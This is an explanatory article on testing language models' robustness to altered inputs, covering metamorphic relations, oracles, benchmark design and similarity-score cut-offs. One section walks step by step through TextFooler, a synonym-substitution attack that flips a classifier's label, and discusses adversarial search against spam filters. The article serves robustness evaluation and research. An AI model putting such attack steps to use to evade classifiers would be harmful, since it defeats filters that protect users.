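# Testing how robust large language models are to changed inputs, in classification and generation

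## What a perturbation test is and what it can show

A perturbation test measures how a language model's output responds to a deliberate change in its input, called a perturbation. The tester changes an input in some stated way (a typing error, a synonym, an added sentence, a different name), runs the model on both versions and compares the results. People phrase the same request in many ways and often mistype it, so a model that handles only one wording well is less useful than its score on a clean benchmark suggests.

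*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) gives an example from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in November 2023. The task was natural language inference, in which the model must say whether a hypothesis follows from a premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). When the premise was "A man is playing the flute into the microphone" and the hypothesis was "A man is playing at a concert", GPT-4 answered "neutral". When the premise was paraphrased as "The man plays the flute into the microphone" and the hypothesis as "At a concert, a man is performing", it answered "entailment".

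If the two versions mean the same thing, we can tell that at least one of those answers is wrong without knowing the right one. The mismatch alone doesn't show which answer is wrong, so we have to judge that separately. Here "neutral" is right, since a man with a flute and a microphone could be at home.

### The parts of a test

The flute item is a classification task. Its output must be one of a fixed set of labels, so a program can compare two outputs by checking whether they are identical. In a generation task the output is free text, such as a summary or a translation, and two good outputs rarely match word for word. A perturbation can also damage only part of the text. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) criticises existing methods for making models robust because they usually treat a generated text as a whole.

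In the flute test, GPT-4 received an instruction and an input text. The instruction, which is the prompt in the narrow sense, was to pick one of the three labels and answer in one word. The input text is the material the instruction applies to, in this case the premise and hypothesis. Cho and colleagues changed only the input text. Other tests change the instruction, and a model's score on one kind of test does not predict its score on the other.

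Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, they compute a probability for every possible next token. The temperature setting controls how often a model picks a token other than the most probable one. Most testers use commercial models through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send a prompt and settings and receive the output, without showing the model's internals.

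Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* that the same prompt can produce different outputs even at the lowest temperature, because of how software and hardware carry out the computation. One answer to each version of the flute example therefore does not establish that the paraphrase caused the switch, since GPT-4 might sometimes have output "entailment" for the original too.

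### Testing without an answer key

In software testing, an oracle is whatever determines whether an output is correct, such as a human label, a second program or a rule. The oracle problem arises when no oracle exists or when using one is impractical.

The standard example is a program that finds the shortest path between points *a* and *b* in a large network. To confirm that no shorter path exists, a tester would have to list all the paths, and their number grows exponentially with the size of the network. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2018) describes a check that avoids this. If every link runs in both directions, the shortest distance from *a* to *b* must equal that from *b* to *a*, so the tester runs the program both ways and compares the lengths. If they differ, the program has a fault, though the tester still doesn't know the true distance.

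The main difficulty in testing language models is getting labels. Text to test on is plentiful, but paying people to label it is expensive. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) adds that teams building on a ready-made model don't have to collect labelled training data, so they usually have none to use for testing. When a model generates free text, there is often no single correct output to use as a label.

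A rule like the one about reversed routes is a metamorphic relation. In its usual form it states that if the inputs stand in a certain relation, the outputs must stand in a certain relation too:

$$R_i(x_1,\dots,x_n) \Rightarrow R_o(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n)), \qquad n \ge 2$$

Here *f* is the system under test, $R_i$ is the input relation and $R_o$ is the output relation. The original input is the source input, and the changed version is the follow-up input. A violation occurs when the input relation holds but the output relation fails.

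For a program that squares numbers, the input relation is $x_2 = -x_1$ and the output relation is $f(x_2) = f(x_1)$, since $x^2 = (-x)^2$. The outputs for 7.3 and −7.3 must therefore agree, whatever they are. For the flute item, the input relation is "$x_2$ is a paraphrase of $x_1$" and the output relation is again $f(x_2) = f(x_1)$, meaning that the label stays the same. On the definition that Chen and colleagues use, a metamorphic relation must involve at least two different inputs. This excludes checking that a sine lies between −1 and 1, which concerns a single input, and sending an identical input twice.

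A tester can write the rule once and apply it to as many inputs as the budget allows. But satisfying the rule is necessary for correctness, not sufficient, so passing shows only that the outputs are consistent. A broken squaring program that returns zero for everything passes the test with 7.3 and −7.3, and with every other number and its negative. Similarly, a model that answered "neutral" to every inference item would pass every paraphrase test.

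### Exact rules and approximate ones

The rule about squares follows from algebra, so any program that violates it has a bug. Apart from tiny rounding errors, the same is true of $\sin(x) = \sin(\pi - x)$, the example that Segura, Sánchez and colleagues use in their survey of the method. For language, both halves of such a rule are matters of judgement.

Someone has to decide whether the follow-up input means the same as the original. In the flute pair, "a man" became "the man", and "playing" at a concert became "performing" at one. Neither change adds evidence of a concert, so the violation stands, but a stricter reader could reasonably want to check. Terragni notes that even a misspelling can turn one word into another.

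Whether a changed output counts as an error depends on the task. Zheng and colleagues give the example of "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent", which should both be labelled "positive" when the choices are positive, neutral and negative. But if the model is asked for a rating from one to five stars, it can correctly give the first sentence four and the second five. With free text, the tester must also decide when two different wordings count as the same answer. Testers often use another model to compute a similarity score for this, but then, as Terragni observes, the score is part of the oracle and adds its own errors.

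The rule for squares follows from the definition of squaring, whereas the rule that paraphrases must get equal answers expresses what users want. Nothing in a language model's basic operation, predicting the next token, implies it. Chen and colleagues report an older example, in which users of a classifier that labels an item by its nearest neighbours expected the order of the class labels to make no difference. The algorithm does not have this property, so a program that implemented it correctly still violated the relation. The users learned something useful about the system even though the code contained no bug. A violation in a language model is likewise best treated as evidence of a fault, which a human judge may overturn. If the judge finds that the model made no error, the violation is a false positive.

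Adding extra spaces is about as close as a change to a text can get to leaving its meaning exactly the same. In *LLMORPH*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) gave GPT-4o a statement that the area where a glacier forms is a cirque, then asked which geological features glaciers form, with instructions to use only that information and to write "unknown" if it could not answer. GPT-4o wrote "unknown", but when random spaces were added to the input, it wrote "cirque". Cho and colleagues count "unknown" as correct, which it is on the passage alone. That label could be disputed, since glaciers do carve cirques, but the two answers are inconsistent either way.

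### Average case, worst case and sensitivity

Published results use the word "robust" for answers to quite different questions. One concerns ordinary noise: how often does the model fail on the slips and rewordings that real users produce? To find out, a tester draws perturbations at random or by a fixed rule and reports an average. Another is whether any permitted change at all makes the model fail, and that calls for a search. In symbols, if *T* is the set of permitted changes and *D* says how often each one occurs, then for an input *x*

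$$\text{average-case failure} = \Pr_{t \sim D}\,[\,f(t(x)) \text{ is wrong}\,]$$

$$\text{worst-case failure} = 1 \text{ if } f(t(x)) \text{ is wrong for some } t \in T, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

A model's average failure rate can be much lower than the chance that at least one rewording of an input makes it fail. Suppose an input has 100 permitted rewordings and the model fails on each with a probability of 1 percent, independently. The average failure rate is 1 percent, but the chance that at least one of the 100 causes a failure is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63 percent. Real failures are not independent, so the figure is only an illustration, but a search for failing rewordings typically exploits this kind of gap.

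On average-case robustness, *Brittlebench* (2026) found that commercial frontier models lost about as much accuracy under perturbation as models with freely downloadable weights. Changes to the surface form of the text did the most harm, while paraphrases written by a language model did comparatively little and occasionally raised the scores of the downloadable models. The average therefore depends on the mix of changes tested.

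TextFooler, introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), is the best-known worst-case test from before ChatGPT. It ranks the words of a text by influence, deleting each in turn and measuring how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls. Starting with the most influential word, it gathers up to 50 near-synonyms, discards those that are a different part of speech or that change the sentence too much according to an automatic similarity score, and tries the rest on the model. If a replacement flips the label, the search ends. Otherwise, it keeps the replacement that lowers confidence most and moves on to the next word. On film reviews, this cut the accuracy of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, from 90.9 to 13.6 percent while changing about 6 percent of the words. The search required 1,134 queries per review. Ordinary users would not try that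 many variations of a review, so the 13.6 percent figure does not represent the accuracy they would have experienced.

It may not be a fair worst case either. Jin and colleagues' human judges found the rewritten texts similar in meaning to the originals. But Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*, examined individual replacements from four word-substitution attacks and concluded that 96 to 99 percent of the attacks they analysed did not preserve the meaning. A search that keeps whatever flips the label will tend to keep the worst synonyms, because changing the meaning is an effective way to change the label.

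Searching for damaging changes does add something beyond the amount of change, though. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced tokens with ones selected to raise the model's prediction error, then compared the results with those from random tokens in the same positions. The selected tokens did more damage in all six models tested. The comparison isolates the effect of the search, but it gives little evidence of how a current commercial model would handle a fair rewording, because the models were small (roughly 1.5 billion parameters or fewer) and neither kind of replacement aimed to preserve meaning.

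Which of the two figures matters depends on who writes the inputs. The operator of a spam filter faces people who will search for a wording that gets through, and should want the worst case. For a tool that sorts customers' emails the average is more informative. (Inputs designed to extract forbidden content from a model, often called jailbreaks, are a different problem, since they aim to defeat a restriction and not to test whether a correct answer survives a change of wording.)

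Sensitivity, unlike consistency, is whether the answer changes when it should. A model that always says "neutral" has perfect average-case and worst-case consistency but no sensitivity. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method that tests for both. Its invariance tests make changes that should not affect the output, such as swapping one city for another in a complaint about an airline. Its directional tests make changes with a known effect. For example, two duplicate questions about population should stop being classed as duplicates when "England" is replaced with "Turkey" in only one of them. Similarly, adding "You are lame" to a tweet addressed to an airline should not make its predicted sentiment more positive. In November 2019, Google's commercial sentiment service failed 34.6 percent of tests of this last kind. Neither invariance nor directional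 tests need labels. Invariance results alone do not show whether a model also responds to changes that should affect its answer.

### A short history

The method began as a way to test ordinary programs. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) observed that testers learn from the tests a program fails and ignore the ones it passes. They proposed building new tests from the passed ones, and called the method metamorphic because the new tests evolve from the old. The idea later exposed more than 100 faults in two widely used C compilers. Those tests deleted code that never runs on a given input and checked that the compiled program still behaved the same on that input.

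Metamorphic testing came late to language systems. Cho and colleagues searched the literature back to 1998 for explicit metamorphic relations on such systems, and the earliest qualifying papers dated from 2018. TextFooler, which came from research on attacks, and CheckList, which came from software testing, followed within about two years. Tests of ChatGPT-era models began in 2023. *METAL* (2023) applied metamorphic relations to large language models, and PromptRobust showed, according to *SALMAN* (2025), that subtle changes to the instruction could shift performance significantly. By 2026, Zheng and colleagues had reviewed 93 studies that combine metamorphic testing with language models, some of which use the models to write the tests. Publication had grown fastest after 2024.

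## Choosing the changes to the input and checking that the meaning survives

Someone planning a perturbation test has to decide what to change, how much to change, and whether the right answer should stay the same afterwards. There are many changes to choose from, and Cho and colleagues compiled 191 metamorphic relations for 24 language tasks from 44 papers. Making sure that the expected answer is still right for the changed text is harder than finding a change to make. If the expected answer is wrong, a correct answer from the model will count as a failure.

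### Levels, intended effects and severity

Researchers usually sort changes by the unit they alter. Most of the examples below come from an imaginary hotel review.

| Level | Should leave the right answer alone | Should change the right answer | Severity setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | "helpful staff" becomes "hlepful staff" | "45 pounds a night" becomes "54 pounds a night", when the question is about the price | Share of characters changed |
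| Word | "helpful" becomes "obliging" | "helpful" becomes "rude" | Share of words changed |
| Sentence | Add "We arrived on a Tuesday" | Add "We will never stay there again" | Number of sentences added, removed or moved |
| Prompt layout | The heading "Review:" becomes "REVIEW -" | The options in a multiple-choice question trade places, so the right letter changes | Number of layout features changed |

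Whether a change to the input should also change the correct output depends on the task. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give the example of replacing "why" with "wherefore". The meaning stays the same, but if the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's, the correct label changes. With capital letters, the expected effect also depends on which letters are changed. In the catalogue by Cho and colleagues, reversing the case of every character in a review should leave its sentiment the same, whereas putting only the nouns and adjectives in capitals should make the sentiment stronger.

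Layout has its own row because it can change without changing any of the content's words. *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) tests layout changes separately from changes to the text. The format changes alter the structural parts of the prompt template, and the text changes add keyboard typos, markup or invisible Unicode characters.

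Severity settings are not comparable between characters and words. Chan and colleagues changed 5, 30 or 50 percent of the units in a text, but changing 5 percent of characters disturbs a text much more than changing 5 percent of words. In a five-letter word, the chance that at least one letter changes is $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23 percent, at the 5 percent setting and 83 percent at the 30 percent setting. Chan and colleagues also measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the output of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, differed between the altered and clean inputs. At the 5 percent setting, the distance was 0.54 for random character changes and 0.13 for synonyms. Anyone claiming that a model "handles synonyms better than typos" therefore needs to report the share of words affected.

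### Three ways of making the changes

Fixed functions, short programs that apply a rule, take the least compute to change the input. *perturber* (2026) describes a service that offers a collection of them. One swaps Latin letters for look-alikes from other alphabets, one flips the case of some letters, and one deletes common words but keeps negations, question words and words that carry logic. Another returns the text unchanged, which gives the tester a control. Each run takes a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, so anyone with the same text and seed gets the same result. Fixed functions need no access to the model under test and take almost no compute, but the model still has to answer every variant. With 200 examples and 200 variants of each, as in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, that is 40,000 runs per task, model and kind of change.

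A language model can rephrase a whole question, whereas a function is mostly limited to crude edits because it doesn't process the text's meaning. *PertEval* (2024) uses one model to rewrite exam questions and a model to grade whether each rewrite still tests the same knowledge. The grading instructions require the rewritten question to be unambiguous and have an equivalent answer. This takes at least two model calls per item and requires access only to the rewriting and grading models. The tester should save the rewrites, since the same instruction may produce different ones next time.

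Models asked to change an input don't always follow the instructions. *METAL* used one prompt that asked a model to swap characters at most three times in each sentence. In one bad result, "Atlan Jayne will leave Qantas tomorrow" became "Atlhn Jaycezwqil jqave Qnotas aorytou". In another, a request for synonyms turned "What's really bad for the body but people keep doing it?" into "What's truly regretful for the dead body simply people go along set it?" These rewrites came from 2023 models. Current models should garble less, but they can still change the meaning in fluent English, which is harder to spot. Cho and colleagues found that false positives persisted when a language model made the changes.

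The last method is to search for changes that make one particular model fail. This needs the most access to the model and usually the most queries. HotFlip, the attack that Chan and colleagues used, requires the model's weights. At each chosen position, it uses the gradient (the direction in which the model's error rises fastest) to shortlist 50 replacement tokens, tries them all, and keeps the one that raises the error most, if any does. TextFooler doesn't need the weights, but it does need the model's confidence in each label. Some APIs return only the text of an answer, so a tester would have to estimate the confidence by sending the same input many times.

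Longer texts take more queries to the model to attack. Against BERT, TextFooler needed an average of 166 queries for film reviews of about 20 words and 4,403 for news articles of about 885. More thorough search methods also need far more queries. Morris and colleagues compared TextFooler's word-by-word search with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a pool of altered texts and combines the most damaging ones to make new ones. When both searches followed the same rules about permitted substitutes, the genetic algorithm raised the success rate on short film reviews from 91 to 95 percent, but it also raised the average number of queries from 77 to 3,226.

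### A search attack step by step

One text that Jin and colleagues attacked with TextFooler was "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The target was a small neural network that had correctly classified the text as negative.

1. **Rank the words.** If $F_Y(X)$ is the score that the model gives the correct label *Y* for the text *X*, the influence of word *w* is the fall in that score when the program deletes the word:

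$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})$$

   where $X_{\setminus w}$ is the text without *w*. If the deletion alone flips the label, the program adds the rise in the new label's score. It then drops words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking, since replacing them would wreck the grammar.

2. **Propose substitutes.** For the most influential word, the program looks up as many as 50 near neighbours in a set of word vectors. These are lists of numbers that stand for words, tuned here so that synonyms lie close together and antonyms far apart.

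3. **Filter them.** It discards any substitute that is a different part of speech or that takes the sentence's similarity score, computed by a second model, below a threshold. With this filter, "expressive" in one review became "affective", and without it "diction".

4. **Try them on the target.** If any substitutes flip the label, the program stops with the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original. If none does, it keeps the most damaging one and returns to step 2 with the next word.

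After "contrived situations" was changed to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", the classifier labeled the line about the characters positive, though most readers would still call it negative.

Much of the attack's effect comes from the ranking. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT's accuracy on short film reviews fell from 86 to 68 percent. With the ranking, it fell to 11.5 percent. Step 3 has a weakness, because the published pseudocode compares each candidate with the already altered text instead of the original, so small changes can add up to a large one.

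### One test set for every model, or an attack on each

An attack fitted to one model finds worse cases for that model, but each model is then tested on different texts. The alternative is to test every model on the same set of altered texts. The best-known example is AdvGLUE, which *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) built from GLUE, a popular collection of English classification tasks. They attacked three stand-in models (BERT, the related RoBERTa, and a group of RoBERTa models voting together) and kept only the altered texts that all three misclassified. They also included hand-written examples and stock distractions, such as a random web address or the words "and true is true" at the end of a sentence.

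Such a test gives every model the same items, so the scores are comparable, but attack success rates from separate studies often aren't. TextFooler's success rate in Jin and colleagues' study was higher than the genetic algorithm's in an earlier study because TextFooler accepted looser synonyms, not because its search was better. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same constraints, the genetic algorithm succeeded more often.

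A fixed set of changed inputs has a drawback, because inputs that fool one model may not fool another. Jin and colleagues took film reviews that had fooled BERT and gave them to two older classifiers, which still got 84 and 85 percent of them right, only about 5 points below their usual accuracy. Transfer was stronger for natural language inference, where texts made to fool BERT lowered the accuracy of two other models from about 85 percent to between 55 and 58 percent. Transfer was also incomplete in the construction of AdvGLUE. Averaged by task, between 41 and 64 percent of the word-level examples that fooled one stand-in model failed to fool both of the others, even though all three models were closely related.

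A fixed set of adversarial examples is hardest for the models its makers attacked and for similar models. A newer model may do well on it because it makes different mistakes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this concern but answer that the examples they kept expose weaknesses that models share. That was a fair reply for the models of 2021, which resembled the attacked models in size and training, but it is weaker for today's models.

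The other problem is contamination, where test items end up in a model's training data. Developers train on vast amounts of text from the web, and a model that has seen an altered item with its label can answer from memory. Wang and colleagues published 738 items and withheld 4,978. To get a score on the withheld items, a participant had to upload the model to a server that ran the test. This works for models whose owners are willing to upload them. If a model is available only through an API, the tester has to send the items to the provider, and their secrecy then depends on what the provider does with its logs.

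Generating new variants with a fresh seed only partly helps, because the model may have memorised the original items if they are public. A drop in accuracy after rewording can then mean that the score on the originals was too high, rather than that rewording confuses the model. Applying fixed rules with a new seed to unpublished texts is a sensible compromise for comparing current models. A search makes more sense for someone who wants to know how badly their own model can fail.

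### How the meaning gets lost

These tests assume that the altered text still has the same correct answer. Random character edits can make a word unrecoverable. If "capital" becomes "apitpul", a reader may not be able to tell whether "What is the apitpul of Australia?" refers to the capital or the population. *METAL* classes all seven of its character-level changes as meaning-preserving, on the grounds that individual characters carry no meaning. That is wrong for digits. Swapping the digits of 12 in "Ana has 12 apples and buys 5 more" changes the total from 17 to 26, so a model that answers 26 is correct.

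Replacing a word with a synonym can change a text's meaning because words have several senses and connotations. Morris and colleagues found a review in which TextFooler had turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier switched from positive to negative, which is a reasonable label for the new text. Some substitutions preserve the correct label in one task but change it in another. Jin and colleagues point out that changing "kid" to "girl" rarely affects the sentiment of a review. In an inference task, though, a premise about a kid in a red hat entails "a kid is running" but not "a girl is running".

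Paraphrasing programs can also alter facts, and people who check their output sometimes miss the change. Wang and colleagues print an example from AdvGLUE in which the task is to decide whether two questions ask the same thing. The first was "Can I learn MMA at the age of 26?" and the second asked the same about the age of 24, so the right answer was no. The program rewrote the first question as "You can learn MMA at 24?" The models then said that the questions matched, which AdvGLUE counts as an error even though the rewritten question means nearly the same as the second.

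### What people make of the altered texts

Human annotators rejected between 53 and 71 percent of the automatically generated examples they saw in Wang and colleagues' study, which doesn't support the paper's claim that around 90 percent of the generated examples either changed the meaning or misled annotators. Two automatic filters removed most of the examples first. To pass them, an example from a word-level attack had to fool all three stand-in models and change no more than 15 percent of the words. Five annotators then labeled it, and it was kept if at least four of them chose the original label. Averaged by task, the filters removed 77 to 85 percent of the examples, and the annotators removed a further 10 to 14 percent of the original total.

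The annotators rejected typos less often than synonyms. On the sentiment task, they rejected about 22 percent of the examples they reviewed from TextBugger, which misspells words, and about 63 percent of those from TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms.

A larger study of readers gives a milder picture. For *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy recruited 378 people to read reviews altered by nine word-level attacks, mixed with unaltered ones. Readers gave 72 percent of the altered texts the original label. The other 28 percent isn't all the fault of the attacks, because the same readers matched the official label on only 89 percent of the unaltered reviews. The nine attacks also differed enormously:

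| Attack | Share of altered texts that readers gave the original label (%) |
|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8 |
| TextFooler | 85.9 |
| FGA | 84.2 |
| PWWS | 74.8 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1 |
| PSO | 63.5 |
| BAE | 55.4 |
| CLARE | 55.4 |
| No attack | 88.8 |

With only two labels, 55 percent is little better than chance. BAE and CLARE, like BERT-Attack, take their substitutes from a language model that fills in blanks. Such a model proposes words that fit the context, and "terrible" fits most places where "wonderful" does. TextFooler's texts, by contrast, did about as well as the unaltered ones.

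That is puzzling, given that AdvGLUE's annotators rejected 63 percent. The filter applied before annotation, which kept only examples that fooled three models, is a more likely cause than the stricter voting rule. A text whose sentiment really has changed will "fool" any competent classifier, so the filter raises the share of invalid examples. AdvGLUE's sentiment items are also single sentences, which leave fewer other words to convey the original opinion. The voting rule alone would reject far fewer texts. If each reader independently gives the original label 86 percent of the time, at least four out of five will do so for about 85 percent of texts, and the rule would reject only about 15 percent.

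The ratings also depend on what the judges are asked. Jin and colleagues asked whether the altered sentence was similar to the original, and the answers averaged 0.91 out of 1 for film reviews. Morris and colleagues objected that people may call two sentences similar when they differ by only a few words, whatever those words are. They asked instead whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, close to "not sure". A review can keep its overall sentiment while several of its words come to mean something else. This also helps explain why Hauser and colleagues, who judged individual replacements, found almost none of the attacks they analysed acceptable. A sentiment test only requires that readers would still give the text the same label, whereas every altered detail may matter for a summary or an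 answer drawn from a passage.

Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's filters until judges on average agreed that the meaning survived. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between sentences, and added a grammar checker. The attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85–95 percent, depending on the dataset, to 5–15 percent. Filters that strict probably discard some fair rewordings, so the lower figures may understate BERT's weakness. But most of the original success evidently depended on substitutions that the stricter rules exclude.

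Later attacks improved on this only somewhat. In *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021), five film fans gave the original label to 78 percent of the reviews altered by a new attack, at least 10 percent more than for the attacks it was compared with. People also find it hard to do better by hand. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people altered film reviews under strict rules, and separate crowdworkers judged the results alongside those of four automatic attacks. Under similar rules, the machine-made texts were comparable to the human-made ones in naturalness and grammar.

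Naturalness is a separate requirement from validity. Readers in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues identified 60 percent of the altered texts as the work of a computer. This may not matter when testing a spam filter, as long as the message still gets across. But if the aim is to estimate how well a model handles text from ordinary users, odd synonyms that no user would write are poor evidence, even when the label is still correct.

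### Scoring the quality of a change automatically

Human checks are slow, so *METAL* proposes a score that a program can compute. Let *s* be the average similarity between the sentences of the original and those of the altered text, as judged by a language model, and let *n* and *n′* be the number of sentences before and after. The quality of the change is

$$q = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \ge 0.98 \\ s \times \dfrac{n'}{n} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

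A quality of 0 marks texts that came back unchanged. Suppose a tester removes two sentences from a ten-sentence article and the average similarity is 0.90. The quality is 0.90 × 8/10 = 0.72. A five-sentence review with some swapped letters and a similarity of 0.85 gets 0.85 × 5/5 = 0.85. If a third text comes back unchanged, the average quality of the three is about 0.52. *METAL* multiplies this average by the violation rate, so that a change can't rank as highly effective merely by producing gibberish.

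The score's length ratio counts sentences, not words, so deleting half the words in every sentence leaves the ratio at 1. Adding sentences raises it, so a four-sentence text padded to six, with a similarity of 0.9, scores 1.35, which is higher than any faithful rewording. Morris and colleagues had to require a sentence similarity of at least 0.98 before judges agreed that the meaning survived. Similarity scores from different models aren't strictly comparable, but with the cut-off at 0.98, a change that satisfied those judges could easily score zero here.

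The formula's biggest gap is that it doesn't take the right answer into account. Swapping a digit in one sentence out of ten barely changes the average similarity, so the program would either treat the text as unchanged or give it a high score, even though the arithmetic problem now has a different answer. Short texts are especially risky because Jin and colleagues noticed that their similarity model responded less to changes of meaning in sentences of under 20 tokens. The score is still useful for removing gibberish before paying people to read a sample of the remaining texts, provided the sample also includes some texts that scored zero.

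## Stating what the output should do, for labels and for generated text

After changing the input, the tester needs the second half of the metamorphic relation, the rule that the outputs must satisfy. This rule usually takes one line of code for a label, but for generated text the tester has to choose how to measure the difference between two outputs and how large a difference counts as a failure. *METAL*, the 2023 framework by Hyun, Guo and Babar, is a useful example because it covers both kinds of task with the same few templates.

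### Five templates

A template is an output rule with blanks for the task and the change to the input. Filling in the blanks gives a metamorphic relation. In the table, *f* is the model, *x* the source input, *x′* the follow-up input, *D* a distance between two outputs and *θ* a threshold.

| Template | In symbols | Suitable outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Same output | $f(x) = f(x')$ | A label, when the change should not matter |
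| Different output | $f(x) \neq f(x')$ | A label, when the change should alter the answer |
| Same output across a set | $f(x_1) = f(x_2) = \dots = f(x_n)$ | A label, when several versions of a text differ only in something irrelevant, such as a name |
| Distance below a threshold | $D(f(x), f(x')) < \theta$ | A summary, free-text answer or ranked list, when the change should not matter |
| Distance below a threshold across a set | $D(f(x_i), f(x_j)) < \theta$ for every pair | The same kinds of output, with several versions of the input |

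Requiring only a "different output" is a weak rule. If an edit turns a positive review into a negative one, a model that switches its label to "neutral" passes the test, even though the correct label is "negative". With free text, almost any two outputs differ by at least a word, so nearly everything passes. None of the five templates can limit the direction of a change, as in CheckList's rule that an added insult must not make the predicted sentiment more positive, because that requires an inequality between two scores.

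The set templates are strict because a single bad pair violates them. Five versions of a text make ten pairs. If each pair independently had a 10 percent chance of failing, the set would fail $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65 percent, of the time. Violation rates for sets are therefore not comparable with those for pairs.

### Comparing labels

Before comparing two labels, a program should convert them to lowercase and remove spaces and any final full stop, so that "Positive." and "positive" match. The comparison needs no threshold or second model.

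News categories can overlap. For example, a story about public money for a football stadium belongs under both sport and politics. If the prompt allows several labels, "sport, politics" and "politics, sport" are the same answer, so the program should compare sets instead of strings. To score partial overlap, it can use the Jaccard index, which is the number of labels the two outputs share divided by the number of distinct labels across both. This gives 1/2 for "sport, politics" against "sport". If the prompt allows only one label, the model may choose sport for the original and politics for the paraphrase. This counts as a violation, although both answers are defensible.

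A test that compares sentiment scores on a continuous scale needs some tolerance, or a change from 0.71 to 0.72 would count as a failure. Cho and colleagues allow a difference of 0.1. On a scale from 0 to 1, a shift from 0.45 to 0.54 therefore passes even though it crosses the midpoint, and a shift between two clearly positive scores, such as 0.80 and 0.95, fails.

Refusals and badly formatted answers are hard to score. Suppose that out of 1,000 pairs, the label flips in 50, and in another 100 one of the outputs is a refusal or a rambling paragraph with no clear label. The violation rate is 15 percent if the tester counts those 100 as violations, 5.6 percent if the tester drops them, and 5 percent if they count as passes. If the model refuses both versions in the same words, a simple string comparison records a pass. Testers should report refusals and unreadable answers separately, because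 a reader can't work out how many there were from a single violation rate.

### Similarity scores with a cut-off

Since good summaries rarely match word for word, *METAL* compares their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model called an encoder computes from a text, and training pushes texts with similar meanings towards lists that point in similar directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists *u* and *v*:

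$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. *METAL* treats a similarity below 0.6 as a violation.

For that figure it cites *Universal Sentence Encoder* (Cer, Yang and colleagues, 2018), which does not propose a point at which two texts become equivalent. Cer and colleagues showed that their two encoders' scores correlated with human ratings of similarity at 0.72 and 0.78. This means that higher scores tend to go with closer meanings, but it doesn't tell a tester where to put the cut-off. They also converted the cosine to another scale:

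$$\text{sim}(u,v) = 1 - \frac{\arccos(\cos(u,v))}{\pi}$$

Two lists at right angles score 0 on the cosine scale but 0.5 on this scale. A cut-off of 0.6 on this scale corresponds to a cosine of only 0.31, so a tester who reports a cut-off of 0.6 needs to name both the encoder and the scale.

A pair of answers from *Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics* (Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus, 2022) shows how the cut-off can fail. The question is "Who makes more money: NFL or Premier League?" Suppose a model answers "National Football League" to the original question and "the NFL" to a misspelt version. Both answers are correct, but they share no words, so exact match and word overlap both give zero. The encoder in that study gave the pair a similarity of 0.50. With a cut-off of 0.6, the test would wrongly count this as a failure caused by the misspelling. The encoder by Cer and colleagues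 might score this pair differently, but any encoder will score some pairs of equivalent answers too low.

A cross-encoder, which processes both answers together, rated the same pair 0.90. But Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus found that it gave "11" and "eleven" a score of 0.09 in that order and 0.89 in reverse. Grading against an answer key has a natural order, but in a perturbation test neither output is the reference, so an arbitrary choice of order could decide the result. The tester should score both orders and look at the pairs where the scores disagree.

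These scores are less reliable when the two answers share no words. Risch, Möller and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models*, compared several of them with human judgements of answer pairs. On a set of English reading questions, the cross-encoder's correlation with human judgements was 0.75 when the answers shared some words and 0.56 when they shared none. On answers to real Google queries, the figures were 0.54 and 0.31. In one of their examples, a passage about the Amazon supports both "40,000" and "tens of thousands" as the number of plant species. The cross-encoder scored the pair 0.55 and people scored it 0.50. The cross-encoder's score is reasonable, but a cut-off of 0.6 would mark the vaguer answer as a failure, even though it may be good enough for some users.

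The opposite error, accepting an output whose meaning has been reversed, may be worse. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a working system meant to catch rewrites that changed an instruction's meaning. It used a cosine similarity cut-off of 0.60, as *METAL* does, but with a different encoder. The system caught none of 56 edits that broke the meaning. The lowest-scoring edit scored 0.83, and changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" scored 0.96. Changing one word is often enough to reverse an instruction, even though a faithful paraphrase can change nearly every word.

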